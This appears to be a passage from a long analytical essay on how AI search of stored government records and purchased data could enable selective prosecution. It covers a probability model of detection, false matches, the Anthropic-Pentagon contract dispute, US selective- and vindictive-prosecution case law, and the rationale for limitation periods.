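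Software may well read loan files far faster than people do. But the test used only four files, which the company already knew came from a fraud case, so it does not show how often the software would flag an honest borrower. Almodovar also did not say how much of the 60 days the investigators spent reading. The claim came from the customer on the day it announced the partnership, when both companies had reason to want an impressive number.

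The unit was to start with multifamily lending (loans on blocks of flats), according to Bisnow's *Fannie Mae Launches AI-Powered Mortgage Fraud Prevention*. At the launch, Fannie Mae had not decided whether to use the software on loans for single-family homes, the kind at issue in the mortgage referrals. Fannie Mae owns or guarantees about one in four single-family mortgages in the country, so extending the software to them would reach a great many households.

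Pulte explained the appeal of Palantir's software by telling reporters that the existing financial crimes division "is only able to root out crime that it gets made aware of", FedScoop reported. The software flags suspicious loans itself, so investigators no longer have to wait for a tip. A tip can serve as the predicate for opening a particular loan file, and scanning every loan removes that step.

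Scanning every loan is still fairer in one respect than demanding all of a named senator's loans, because it applies the same test to everyone. If the software worked, it would flag a cabinet member's paperwork as readily as a critic's. Bias can enter afterwards, when someone chooses which flagged names to refer to the Justice Department.

### How likely a search is to find something

The earlier calculation about a driver assumed that an official would find every infraction on file. A simple model can drop that assumption. Let *r* be the number of traceable infractions a person commits each year, *d* the share of them that a search finds, *T* the time for which the agency keeps records, and *L* the limitation period. The expected number of chargeable infractions that a search will find is then

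*N* = *r* × *d* × min(*T*, *L*)

and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−*N*). The formula uses the shorter of the two periods because officials cannot find an offence after deletion and cannot charge one after the limitation period ends.

The illustrative inputs below describe someone who commits two traceable infractions a year, each with a five-year limitation period. An investigator who can read only a small part of the file finds 1 per cent of the infractions, and AI finds half.

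| Search | Records kept | *N* | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator, *d* = 0.01 | 5 years | 0.1 | 10% |
| AI, *d* = 0.5 | 5 years | 5 | 99% |
| AI, *d* = 0.5 | 1 year | 1 | 63% |
| AI, *d* = 0.5 | 21 days | 0.06 | 6% |

Since *d* and *T* are multiplied together, keeping records for a fiftieth of the time cancels out a fiftyfold improvement in searching. To bring the chance back to 10 per cent after AI arrives, the agency would have to cut retention from five years to about five weeks. Cutting it from twenty years to ten would not change the chance, because the older offences are already past the limitation period, though records of them could still embarrass someone or get them fired.

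The 99 per cent chance of exposure applies to someone who commits two traceable infractions a year, and many people don't. Someone who commits one every ten years would have a 22 per cent chance of exposure under the same AI search of five years of records. If half the population committed four a year and the other half none, the average would still be two, but a search of a randomly chosen person could find a real offence at most half the time.

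The model also overstates what AI adds for prominent targets, because an agency that assigns a team to a senator may find half of what is there without any software. An agency usually wouldn't search the café owner's records without AI.

### False matches

A search that covers millions of people will flag many who have done nothing wrong, even if it is quite accurate. Suppose an agency checks 10 million people for a type of benefit fraud that 10,000 of them have committed. The software catches 90 per cent of the offenders, or 9,000 people, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or 99,900 people. Only about 8 per cent of the 108,900 people flagged are guilty. If the agency could cut the rate of wrong flags to 0.1 per cent, the software would flag 18,990 people, and more than half of them would still be innocent.

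Searching one person's file for any offence has a similar problem. Suppose the café owner has never broken a rule, five years of her records contain 5,000 entries, and the software wrongly flags one entry in a thousand. The search will produce about five false leads on average, with an over 99 per cent chance of at least one. A fair investigator would check them and close the file, but an official who wanted a pretext could stop at the most promising one and order an inspection, which would take up the owner's time and money whatever it found. With only 21 days of records, the chance of even one false lead falls to about 6 per cent, so deletion also protects people who have obeyed the rules.

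Human reviewers may not always catch such errors. A study cited by Just Security found that five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. Reviewers may also defer to the software, which psychologists call automation bias, and may fear blame for ignoring a real warning more than for acting on a false one. A person flagged by mistake may then lose an immigration benefit or be put on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

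### Records the government can buy

A retention limit applies only to the agency's own copy of the records. If a police force deletes location records after 21 days but a commercial data broker keeps similar records for five years, the force can buy the broker's records and search back five years while still complying with its limit.

American law largely allows government agencies to buy people's data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a person's location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended the rule to much shorter periods. Agencies say these decisions cover only records they compel a company to produce, and that they may buy similar data without a warrant. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, agrees that current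 law allows this. He told Nolan (*OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026) that buying huge amounts of data and analysing it with AI could amount to mass surveillance in practice.

The purchases appear to be large. According to Just Security, the news site Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The Defense Department admits that it buys commercial data but has not disclosed how much.

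The best argument for requiring the government to get a warrant for data that any advertiser can buy is that the government, unlike an advertiser, can prosecute people. Members of both parties have found this persuasive, and in 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data for which they would otherwise need a warrant. The Senate did not take it up. A federal policy framework from the same year mentions restricting access and deleting Americans' details, but each agency decides which of these protections to apply.

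### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Purchased data was also central to a 2026 dispute between the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

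In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive said that the company supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence but that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He mainly argued that legality is too weak a limit, because the government can already legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

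Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", DW reported. He also said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A military commander has good reason to refuse such an arrangement.

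The Pentagon and Anthropic could both say they opposed mass surveillance because only Anthropic counted the analysis of purchased data as part of it. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* summarises reports by the New York Times and the Atlantic that this was the last sticking point. Michael wanted permission to process commercial data, including location data and browsing histories. Anthropic offered its models for classified material that the National Security Agency gathers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, on condition that the Pentagon made a binding promise to leave commercial data on Americans alone, but the Pentagon refused.

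On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Hours later OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Its contract allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) points out that this wording does not cover public information, and Jain adds that the Pentagon could later change the policies the contract relies on.

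Anthropic sued, and two courts have reached different conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. These rulings concern how the government treated Anthropic and do not settle whether an agency may run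 AI over data it has bought.

A supplier's terms would be a weak way to limit access. Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. It would have had to rely on the department's word or a leak. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* that neither the Pentagon nor a company should be writing these rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that existing policy on AI was sufficient and that the quarrel was mostly about personalities and politics. He may be right about the quarrel, but existing policy still largely leaves data purchases to the agencies that make them.

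### Fear of being recorded

People may change their behaviour long before an official searches for anything. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney argued this in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, published on Schneier on Security in July 2026. They expect systems that detect every act of littering or jaywalking, add it to the offender's government record and impose a fine at once. They say that surveillance, personalised treatment, uncertainty and authority all make people censor themselves, that each adds to the others, and that AI brings them together.

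Schneier and Penney worry most that social change will gradually decline. Same-sex relationships and marijuana were once illegal and widely condemned. They became accepted while still illegal, and only later became legal. That took people who were willing to break the law and show others that little harm followed. If people expect to be caught, fewer will take that risk.

The essay is a forecast and does not measure how much people have changed their behavior. It also describes fines that reach everyone immediately, which would leave officials no unpunished offenses to use against people later. A system that records everything and punishes only some people would add the uncertainty that Trudolyubov described in Russia, and could well frighten people more than immediate fines would.

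Schneier and Penney include limits on data retention among their remedies, and the history they recount helps explain why. Someone who smoked marijuana at a party in 1985 usually left no record that an official could look up after the law had changed. Today, if a camera records someone breaking a similar law and an agency keeps and indexes the footage, the offense may still be on file decades later, when the public no longer cares about it.

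## Selective and vindictive prosecution in American courts

A person charged over an old record can admit the offence and still ask a judge to throw out the case by arguing that the government picked them for a forbidden reason. American courts have recognised this claim since 1886 but have hardly ever upheld it. If they upheld it whenever officials chose a target out of bias, there would be much less reason to delete records as a precaution.

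### What a defendant must prove

A defendant who claims selective prosecution must show discriminatory effect, meaning that the government did not prosecute other people who had done the same thing, and discriminatory purpose, meaning that a forbidden reason lay behind the choice. The defendant needs "clear evidence" of both, because judges presume that prosecutors have done their job properly. *United States of America v. LaMonica McIver*, a 2025 ruling by the federal trial court in New Jersey, collects these standards from higher court decisions.

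To prove discriminatory effect, a defendant usually has to identify a comparator, a person in the same legal position whom the government did not charge. Several federal appeals courts accept a comparator only if no legitimate factor could justify treating the two people differently. Judges may consider how strong the evidence was in each case, how much each prosecution would deter others and what the government's priorities were. A prosecutor who can show a real difference on any of these factors will normally win.

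Suppose the city charges the driver who campaigned against the mayor with doing 45 in a 30 zone. To show selective prosecution, she needs to find drivers who went at least as fast on that road and were photographed as clearly, but weren't charged. The city holds those photographs, and she can get them only through discovery, the stage at which a court orders one side to hand documents to the other. If the city has already deleted them under a thirty-day limit, she can't use them to make the comparison.

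She would then have to prove that the city charged her because of the campaign. In *Selective and vindictive prosecution*, the legal scholar Rory Little notes that judges are unwilling to find a bad motive when the defendant seems guilty. This is a particular problem for anyone officials catch by searching old records, since the search will usually have found a real violation.

### From Yick Wo to Bass

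In the earliest of the leading cases, *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the defendants won. In 1880 San Francisco made it a crime to run a laundry in a wooden building without permission from the city's supervisors, and about 310 of its 320 laundries were wooden. More than 200 Chinese owners applied, and the supervisors refused them all but approved every other applicant except one. Yick Wo, who had run a laundry in the same building for 22 years, went to jail for not paying a $10 fine. A unanimous Supreme Court ordered his release, holding that the city had applied a neutral law "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". His evidence was unusually good because anyone could count the permits and the city admitted the facts.

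*Oyler v. Boles* (1962) made selective prosecution much harder to prove. Two West Virginia prisoners serving life sentences under a repeat-offender law argued that prosecutors applied it to only a minority of the men it covered. The Court held that "some selectivity in enforcement" does not by itself violate the Constitution. Even if the figures suggested a policy of selecting defendants, the prisoners had not alleged that prosecutors chose them on a ground such as race or religion.

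David Wayte did allege a forbidden ground. In 1980 the government required young men to register for a possible military draft, and by one estimate about 674,000 did not. Wayte wrote to the president and other officials that he had not registered and would not. At first the government prosecuted only men who reported themselves in this way or whom others reported, after giving them several chances to register. By the time it charged Wayte, it had charged a dozen or so men, all open opponents of the draft.

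In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two against David Wayte, who had refused to register for the draft. The majority held that his claim required the government to have acted because of his protest, and that merely knowing its policy would fall mostly on protesters was not enough. It also accepted relying on reports as a sensible interim way to find offenders. The government could not defend that method so easily today, because an agency that can check all its files against a list of offences can find quiet offenders as well as vocal ones. If it then charged only the vocal ones, it would be choosing to do so.

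*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made it difficult for defendants even to obtain discovery on a claim of selective prosecution. A group of black men in Los Angeles, charged with selling crack cocaine, suspected that federal prosecutors left white dealers to the state courts, where sentences were much lighter. They offered a list of 24 crack cases that the local federal public defender's office had closed in 1991, all with black defendants. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that this did not entitle them to see the prosecutors' files, because they had not identified any white dealer whom federal prosecutors could have charged but did not.

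Chief Justice William Rehnquist also rejected the assumption that people of all races commit every type of crime at the same rate. He noted that more than 90 per cent of people sentenced in federal court for crack trafficking in 1994 were black. But that figure depends partly on whom prosecutors had charged, which is what the defendants wanted to investigate.

National statistics also failed to secure discovery in *United States v. Bass* (2002). John Bass, who faced a possible death sentence for two killings in Michigan, showed that the federal government charged black people with death-eligible crimes more than twice as often as white people and made plea bargains with white defendants more often. The Court reversed an order for discovery without hearing argument. It said that raw statistics about overall charges do not show how the government charged defendants in the same position as Bass.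 Under *Armstrong* and *Bass*, a defendant who wants documents needs "some evidence" of both discriminatory effect and discriminatory purpose. This is less than the clear evidence needed to win, but almost no defendant has that much.

### Proof in the government's files

The defendant therefore needs comparators to get the files, but can usually find comparators only in those files. Little notes that critics call this a Catch-22. He also quotes a 2009 article by Stephanos Bibas, now a federal appeals judge, who thought the last successful claim of racially selective prosecution was probably *Yick Wo*. The rule stops most claims before anyone learns whether they are true, so the long run of failures is weak evidence of how often prosecutors choose people for bad reasons.

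Courts have reasons for requiring evidence of selective prosecution before they grant discovery. Discovery delays trials, reveals how prosecutors decide which cases to pursue and takes up their time. If a bare allegation were enough, many guilty defendants would make one. The New Jersey judge in *United States of America v. LaMonica McIver* also worried that if officials' partisan remarks were enough, every defendant from the other party could demand discovery. These are good arguments for requiring some evidence, but they do less to justify requiring evidence that only the government has.

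Selective prosecution claims rarely succeed, and one that did in 2024 was reversed within months. Robert Rundo led the Rise Above Movement, a white supremacist group that fought counter-protesters at rallies in California, and federal prosecutors charged him under a law against rioting. A federal judge dismissed the case in February because prosecutors had not charged far-left activists who, in his view, had behaved at least as badly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the dismissal in July, finding that the activists were not a proper comparison.

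Some defendants find possible evidence of selective prosecution by luck. A Texas court sentenced Carlos Ayestas to death for the 1995 murder of Santiaga Paneque. *Fifth Circuit Judge Criticizes Colleagues Over En Banc Grant* (Curriden, 2026) reports that his selective prosecution claim rests on an internal memo that he says recommended the death penalty partly because he was not a citizen. According to *Using Collateral Order Doctrine, Split 5th Circuit Vacates Discovery Order* (Mealey's, 2026), a magistrate judge then ordered the district attorney to produce charging memos for comparable capital defendants over thirty years. In March, an appeals panel cancelled the order two to one and dismissed the claim.

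In July the full Fifth Circuit (2026) set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the dispute. Judge Jerry Smith objected that the murder was more than 31 years old and that the order was unreasonably burdensome. Ayestas may still lose, but he got this far because the office kept a memo from the 1990s.

### Punishing people for using their rights

Vindictive prosecution means charging someone to punish them for using a legal right, such as suing the government or appealing a conviction. The defendant does not need to identify a similar person who was not charged, which makes the claim easier for someone with a distinctive history. Courts ask whether the government would have brought the charge if the defendant had not used the right.

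The doctrine of vindictive prosecution began with defendants who appealed their convictions. In *Blackledge v. Perry* (1974), a North Carolina prisoner convicted of a minor assault used his right to a new trial, and the prosecutor responded by charging him with a felony for the same fight. The Supreme Court held that the circumstances themselves raised a realistic likelihood of vindictiveness, and that other prisoners might be afraid to appeal. It did not require proof that the prosecutor bore him a grudge. Such circumstances create a presumption of vindictiveness, and the government then has to give an objective reason for the charge.

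The Court soon limited the idea. Paul Hayes faced a charge in Kentucky over a forged cheque for $88.30, and the prosecutor offered to recommend five years if he pleaded guilty. He refused, so the prosecutor carried out a threat to charge him as a habitual criminal, and he received a life sentence. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978) the Court upheld this by five votes to four as a normal part of plea bargaining, though Hayes seems to have received the longer sentence because he insisted on a trial. In *United States v. Goodwin* (1982) the Court declined to presume vindictiveness when a prosecutor added a felony charge before trial, reasoning that prosecutors are still deciding what to charge at that stage.

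A defendant who cannot rely on the presumption must prove actual vindictiveness, which in practice often means finding an admission. Officials who choose a target for private reasons are unlikely to admit it, though they may reveal it in a television interview.

### The case against Kilmar Abrego Garcia

On 15 March 2025 the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran living in Maryland, to El Salvador through what it called an "administrative error". He sued, and on 10 April the Supreme Court upheld an order that the government facilitate his return. The government then charged him with smuggling migrants, based mainly on a traffic stop in Tennessee in November 2022.

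In *United States of America v. Kilmar Armando Abrego Garcia* (2026), Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee dismissed the indictment on 22 May. He relied heavily on the dates of the government's actions. Federal agents had opened an investigation in December 2022, weeks after the traffic stop. They closed it on 1 April 2025, after the deportation, recording that they had "accomplished all goals for this case". On 17 April, a week after the Supreme Court ruled, they reopened it. The next day the Department of Homeland Security published a police body-camera image from the stop. A grand jury indicted Abrego Garcia on 21 May, and he was back in the United States by 6 June.

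Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, came close to an admission on the day of the return, when he told Fox News that the government had started investigating Abrego Garcia after a judge in Maryland questioned its decision to deport him. Emails showed that one of Blanche's aides, Aakash Singh, had asked for a draft complaint, called the case a "top priority" and told the prosecutors to wait for "clearance". Neither Blanche nor Singh testified at the hearing in February 2026.

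The government said investigators had found new evidence, including a witness, Jose Hernandez-Reyes, who said he had paid Abrego Garcia to drive migrants and that Abrego Garcia had carried about 600 a year. It also said that Robert McGuire, the acting US attorney in Nashville, had decided alone to bring charges. Crenshaw rejected both explanations. Agents could have found the witness at any time since 2022 and looked for him only after the lawsuit succeeded. McGuire had begun drafting charges two days after he first heard of the case, and the head of his criminal division had recommended against charging and resigned on the day of the indictment.

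Crenshaw dismissed the case because the government had failed to rebut the presumption of vindictiveness. He did not find actual vindictiveness, although he thought the evidence came close. He also made no finding that Abrego Garcia was innocent, and if the witness told the truth, the doctrine frees someone who ran a large smuggling business for years. But the witness had a reason to please the government, since he was serving a sentence himself and agents later confirmed that he had gone to a halfway house instead of being deported.

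Crenshaw held that new evidence can rebut the presumption of vindictiveness only if it explains why the government changed its mind and the government could not have found it earlier with reasonable diligence. Under that test, officials who lost a lawsuit to someone and ran an AI search on them the following week could not justify a charge with footage the government had held for years. They might argue that nobody could have searched so much footage before AI. Crenshaw acknowledged that his appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had never directly defined new evidence, so other judges may decide differently.

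A short retention limit probably would not have prevented this prosecution. The Tennessee police reported the stop to federal agents at once and an investigation followed within weeks, and retention rules commonly exempt records that investigators are using.

The Justice Department gave notice on 22 June that it would appeal the dismissal, according to ABC News' *DOJ to appeal judge's order dismissing Kilmar Abrego Garcia's human smuggling case* (2026). Loller's *Justice Department pushes to revive criminal case against Kilmar Abrego Garcia* (2026) reported in August that the department had told the appeals court that Crenshaw was wrong. The court has not yet announced a decision.

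### LaMonica McIver's claim

LaMonica McIver, a Democratic member of Congress from New Jersey, went to inspect an immigration detention centre in Newark on 9 May 2025. Federal agents arrested the city's mayor outside the gate for trespassing, a charge prosecutors later dropped. Prosecutors charged McIver with assaulting and impeding the agents during the scuffle around the arrest. She faces up to 17 years in prison.

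McIver offered as comparators the people charged under the same statute after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. On his first day back in office, Trump pardoned those already convicted and ordered the Justice Department to seek dismissal of the pending cases. She argued that the government had dropped cases against people who had beaten police officers but was prosecuting a congresswoman who had hurt nobody.

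The trial judge rejected the comparison. He found that the government had investigated the rioters on an enormous scale and prosecuted them, and that the charges ended only because of the president's proclamation. He also thought the rioters' conduct was too different from McIver's, citing among other things her own argument that they had behaved much worse. He rejected the vindictiveness claim too. He found that officials' hostile remarks were not specifically about her, and he gave no weight to statements from Homeland Security because that department does not decide whom to prosecute. He noted that two other members of Congress at the scene had not been charged. He then refused discovery.

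In August 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, held two to one that it could not consider these claims until after a trial. The majority reasoned that a defendant who was a victim of bias has a right to have the charges dismissed but no right to avoid being tried. The court sent one of the three charges back to the trial judge to decide whether it covers legislative work that the Constitution protects. Bibas was in the majority (Klasfeld, 2026, *Rep. McIver loses bid to dismiss criminal case*).

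Judge Thomas Ambro dissented and would have allowed discovery. He pointed out that the rioters were more culpable than McIver, so the differences between them made bias more likely. He read the proclamation as pardoning only people already convicted, which would mean the government had simply dropped the pending cases. He also thought Homeland Security's hostility could matter if the department had helped bring about the prosecution. In *United States v. Adams* (1989), the Sixth Circuit had allowed discovery into whether another agency was behind the tax prosecution of an employee who had sued that agency.

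Ambro has the better argument about the rioters. Barring worse offenders as comparators makes little sense, because prosecutors who spare serious offenders and charge minor ones give more cause for suspicion than prosecutors who do the reverse. The majority's answer on timing is easier to defend, since otherwise every defendant could halt a trial by alleging bias. But it means McIver must stand trial before any appeals court will consider whether the government had a lawful reason to charge her. The full court declined to reconsider in November (Chastain, 2026, *Appeals Court Refuses to Reconsider Rep. McIver's ICE Assault Case*).

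### Trump, Hunter Biden and Comey

Two years earlier, Donald Trump and President Biden's son Hunter were both complaining of political prosecution. Trump accused Biden of targeting him. He argued that the federal case over his attempts to overturn the 2020 election was selective, because other politicians had disputed election results without being charged, and vindictive, because prosecutors wanted to stop him from returning to office. In August 2024 Judge Tanya Chutkan refused to dismiss the case. She found that Trump was charged with knowingly using false statements to further criminal conspiracies, which the other politicians had not done, and that press reports about Biden's wishes did not prove the prosecutors' motive. In February 2024 a New York judge had rejected a similar claim in the hush-money case.

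Two federal judges rejected Hunter Biden's claims of selective and vindictive prosecution in April 2024. In Delaware, prosecutors had charged him with lying about his drug use when he bought a gun. He said that they rarely brought such a charge alone and had abandoned a lenient plea deal under pressure from Republicans. Judge Maryellen Noreika, a Trump appointee, found that he had not identified anyone in a similar position whom prosecutors had chosen not to charge. She also found it implausible that his father's administration had targeted him because he was the president's son. A judge in Los Angeles rejected his claims in a separate tax case. President Biden pardoned him that December and said that prosecutors had treated him selectively and unfairly.

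These rulings make it harder to argue that judges protect only their own side. They also show that a failed claim proves little, since supporters of both Trump and Hunter Biden can say the defendant never got the documents that might have supported his claim.

James Comey, whom Trump fired as FBI director in 2017, seemed to have much stronger evidence. In September 2025 Trump publicly urged his attorney general to act against Comey, Adam Schiff and Letitia James, calling them "guilty as hell". Lindsey Halligan, the new US attorney, soon obtained an indictment accusing Comey of lying to Congress. In October, Little wrote that Trump's statements looked like the "smoking gun" that critics of the doctrine had said was so hard to find. No judge decided whether the statements were enough, because the ruling that Halligan had been unlawfully appointed, which ended James's case, ended Comey's too.

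Judge Aileen Cannon had dismissed Trump's Florida classified documents case on similar grounds in 2024, finding the special counsel's appointment unlawful. Judges often prefer to rule on a narrow defect of this kind than on a prosecutor's motives, and the defendant goes free either way. But such a ruling gives the next defendant no guidance, and the government can avoid the problem by appointing its prosecutors properly.

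Comey is now fighting a second case, over a photograph of seashells arranged to read "86 47". "Eighty-six" is slang for "get rid of", and Trump is the 47th president. Comey has asked the court to dismiss the case. Roberts (2026), in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, finds the charges comical but thinks they may well go to trial.

### Easier tests

Some courts have made it easier to challenge the police than to challenge prosecutors. In *United States v. Davis* (2015), the full Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, considered "stash house" stings, in which undercover agents recruit people to rob a drug house that does not exist. Of 94 people caught in these stings in the Chicago area, 75 were black. The court held that *Armstrong* does not govern requests for documents from agents, because its presumption of good faith protects prosecutors' decisions, while courts question police officers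 about their conduct every day. Appeals courts in Philadelphia (2017) and San Francisco (2018) took the same approach.

According to *United States of America v. LaMonica McIver*, a defendant in the Philadelphia court's area can now get documents about police bias without first naming a similar person who was treated differently, but must still offer enough to support a reasonable inference of bias. The standard for winning a bias claim has not changed, but defendants in Chicago benefited from the document stage alone. In 2018, while judges there were examining the stings together, prosecutors offered many defendants much shorter sentences.

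This distinction suits stored records fairly well, because police officers or investigators often run the look-back searches. A defendant could ask who searched for their name, when and why, and a search log would provide part of that information. If the prosecutor ran the search, the stricter *Armstrong* test would probably apply.

Massachusetts has gone further. In *Commonwealth v. Long* (2020), Boston police looked up the number plate of a Mercedes driven by a black man, learned that the car lacked a valid inspection, stopped it and found a gun. The state's highest court held that a driver no longer needs statistics to challenge such a stop, but must raise a reasonable inference, from all the circumstances, that race played a part. The state must then prove that it had a reason unrelated to race, or lose the evidence. The court later extended this approach beyond traffic stops. In *Commonwealth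 v. Dilworth* (2024), it upheld the dismissal of gun charges after prosecutors refused to disclose records of how Boston police chose people to watch on Snapchat.

The traffic stop in *Long* is a small-scale example of the kind of search that worries critics of stored records. The officers started with a driver, consulted a database and found an infraction. The Massachusetts test covers the officers' reasons for looking, which the federal test for prosecutors largely omits.

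California's Racial Justice Act, which took effect in 2021, replaces much of the federal test for claims based on race, ethnicity or national origin. A defendant can win without proving that anyone meant to discriminate if prosecutors in the county have more often sought serious charges against people of the defendant's race than against others who did similar things. The cases compared need only be similar, statistics count as evidence, and the defendant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Defendants can obtain records by giving a plausible factual basis for the claim. In 2023 a Contra Costa County judge used the Act to throw out gang allegations that could have sent four black men to prison for life without parole, after finding that prosecutors had sought that punishment more often against black defendants.

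The Act does not protect people whom prosecutors chose for their political views. Its method would be hard to apply to them, because courts can count defendants by race but have no reliable count of those who had angered officials. A civil case from Washington, D.C., offers a little more help to people targeted for their speech. In 2020 the police let Black Lives Matter protesters paint streets and walls, but arrested two anti-abortion protesters for chalking "Black Pre-Born Lives Matter" on a pavement. A federal appeals court revived a lawsuit by the anti-abortion protesters' group in 2023, holding that the group did not have to prove hostility towards its views. The group still had to identify people in a similar position whom the police had not arrested, and it could do so because the painting was public and the police had watched it happen.

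### How often courts step in now

No official body counts claims of selective prosecution, but Just Security's *Zero Evidence* tallies recent disputes under the second Trump administration. By late August 2026, it had recorded at least 18 refusals by grand juries to indict. In 2016, the last year for which the Justice Department published figures, grand juries refused six times in more than 150,000 matters. *Zero Evidence* also listed at least 16 grand jury subpoenas, which are demands for documents or testimony, that judges had blocked or prosecutors had withdrawn. Twelve of these subpoenas went to people or bodies that had opposed the president or his policies.

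The tally covers more than selective prosecution. Grand juries give no reasons for refusing to indict, and some may have thought the evidence weak. The tally also includes unrelated failures such as procedural mistakes, and its compilers are plainly critical of the administration. Even so, 18 known refusals would be far too many to attribute to chance if grand juries still refused at the old rate. Just Security also cites a New York Times analysis of cases against protesters and immigrants accused of assaulting officers. Nearly half of those cases ended in dismissal, withdrawal or acquittal.

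Judges have been most willing to intervene over subpoenas. In March 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked two that sought records from the Federal Reserve about its chair, Jerome Powell. He found "essentially zero evidence" of a crime and concluded that the government wanted to pressure Powell into cutting interest rates or resigning. In June Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz in Minnesota blocked six subpoenas to state and local officials, including Governor Tim Walz, finding that prosecutors meant to harass and coerce them. Neither judge needed evidence that similar people had been treated differently, because each inferred an improper purpose from the president's public statements and the thin evidence of any offence.

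This is a real change from the long record of failed claims since *Yick Wo*. The premise that courts rarely stop a biased choice of target is now too strong for well-known opponents of the president, who have lawyers and often a public statement from the president or a senior official that names them. It remains sound for most other people, because a licensing inspector who dislikes a café owner, for example, is unlikely to say so publicly.

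The recent rulings on subpoenas also depend on the government having to ask someone else for the records. The Federal Reserve could object before prosecutors read its files. When an agency searches its own database, no outside party receives a demand that it could challenge. A judge will learn of the search only if it leads to a charge and the defendant finds out how the case began.

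## Limitation periods: a time limit on punishment

A defendant who claims that prosecutors chose her for a bad reason has to prove what they were thinking, but if the limitation period set by statute has run out, she only has to prove the date. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statute of Limitations Defenses*, a page from an archived manual for prosecutors, calls the limit "an arbitrary cutoff point". The defendant does not have to show that the delay harmed her, and the prosecutor's motive is irrelevant.

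The idea that time limits protect people from malice dates back at least to around 350 BC, when the Athenian orator Demosthenes wrote *For Phormio*, a speech defending a former slave who had become a banker. Phormio's stepson Apollodorus was suing him over events more than twenty years old. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, the speaker tells the jury that the lawgiver Solon set a five-year limit purely to protect people from "malicious and baseless actions". He argues that five years gave anyone with a real grievance enough time to recover what he was owed, and that a longer silence suggested the claim was false. He adds that Solon knew witnesses die, so he made the law a witness in their place.

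This is weak evidence of why the limit existed, because it is a lawyer's argument and Athenians liked to credit respected laws to Solon. The suit was also a private one over money. A creditor who waits twenty years may well have invented the debt, but an official who brings a charge late may not have known about the offence. Delay is therefore little help in judging whether a charge based on stored records is true, and a time limit meant to protect against malicious charges needs a different justification.

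### The reasons for a time limit

Robert Toussie had to register for the American military draft within five days of turning eighteen in June 1959, and never did. A grand jury indicted him in May 1967. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *Toussie v. United States* (1970), which contains the standard modern account of why time limits exist. They spare people from defending themselves once time has obscured the facts, reduce the danger of punishment for acts "in the far-distant past", and encourage officials to investigate promptly. The Court added that judges should read these statutes in favour of repose, the security of knowing that an old matter is closed.

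Wayne LaFave's treatise on criminal procedure gives the need for fresh evidence as the first reason for limitation periods, because stale evidence can lead to innocent people being convicted. It also says that time limits "lessen the possibility of blackmail". This second reason is closest to the worry that officials will hold infractions in reserve, since an official cannot credibly threaten a prosecution that the law no longer allows.

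*Between Due Process and Forgiveness* (Kitai-Sangero, 2013) examines the usual justifications for limitation periods and finds most of them weak. Rinat Kitai-Sangero, an Israeli law professor, accepts that memories fade and alibi witnesses disappear. But legislators usually allow more time for serious crimes, and people don't remember a crime better merely because the law ranks it as more serious. If fairness to the defence were the main purpose, it might make more sense to presume that a long delay had harmed the defendant and let prosecutors prove otherwise. Penalising lazy investigators doesn't fully explain the limits either, because they expire even when the police have worked hard or a victim has told nobody for years.

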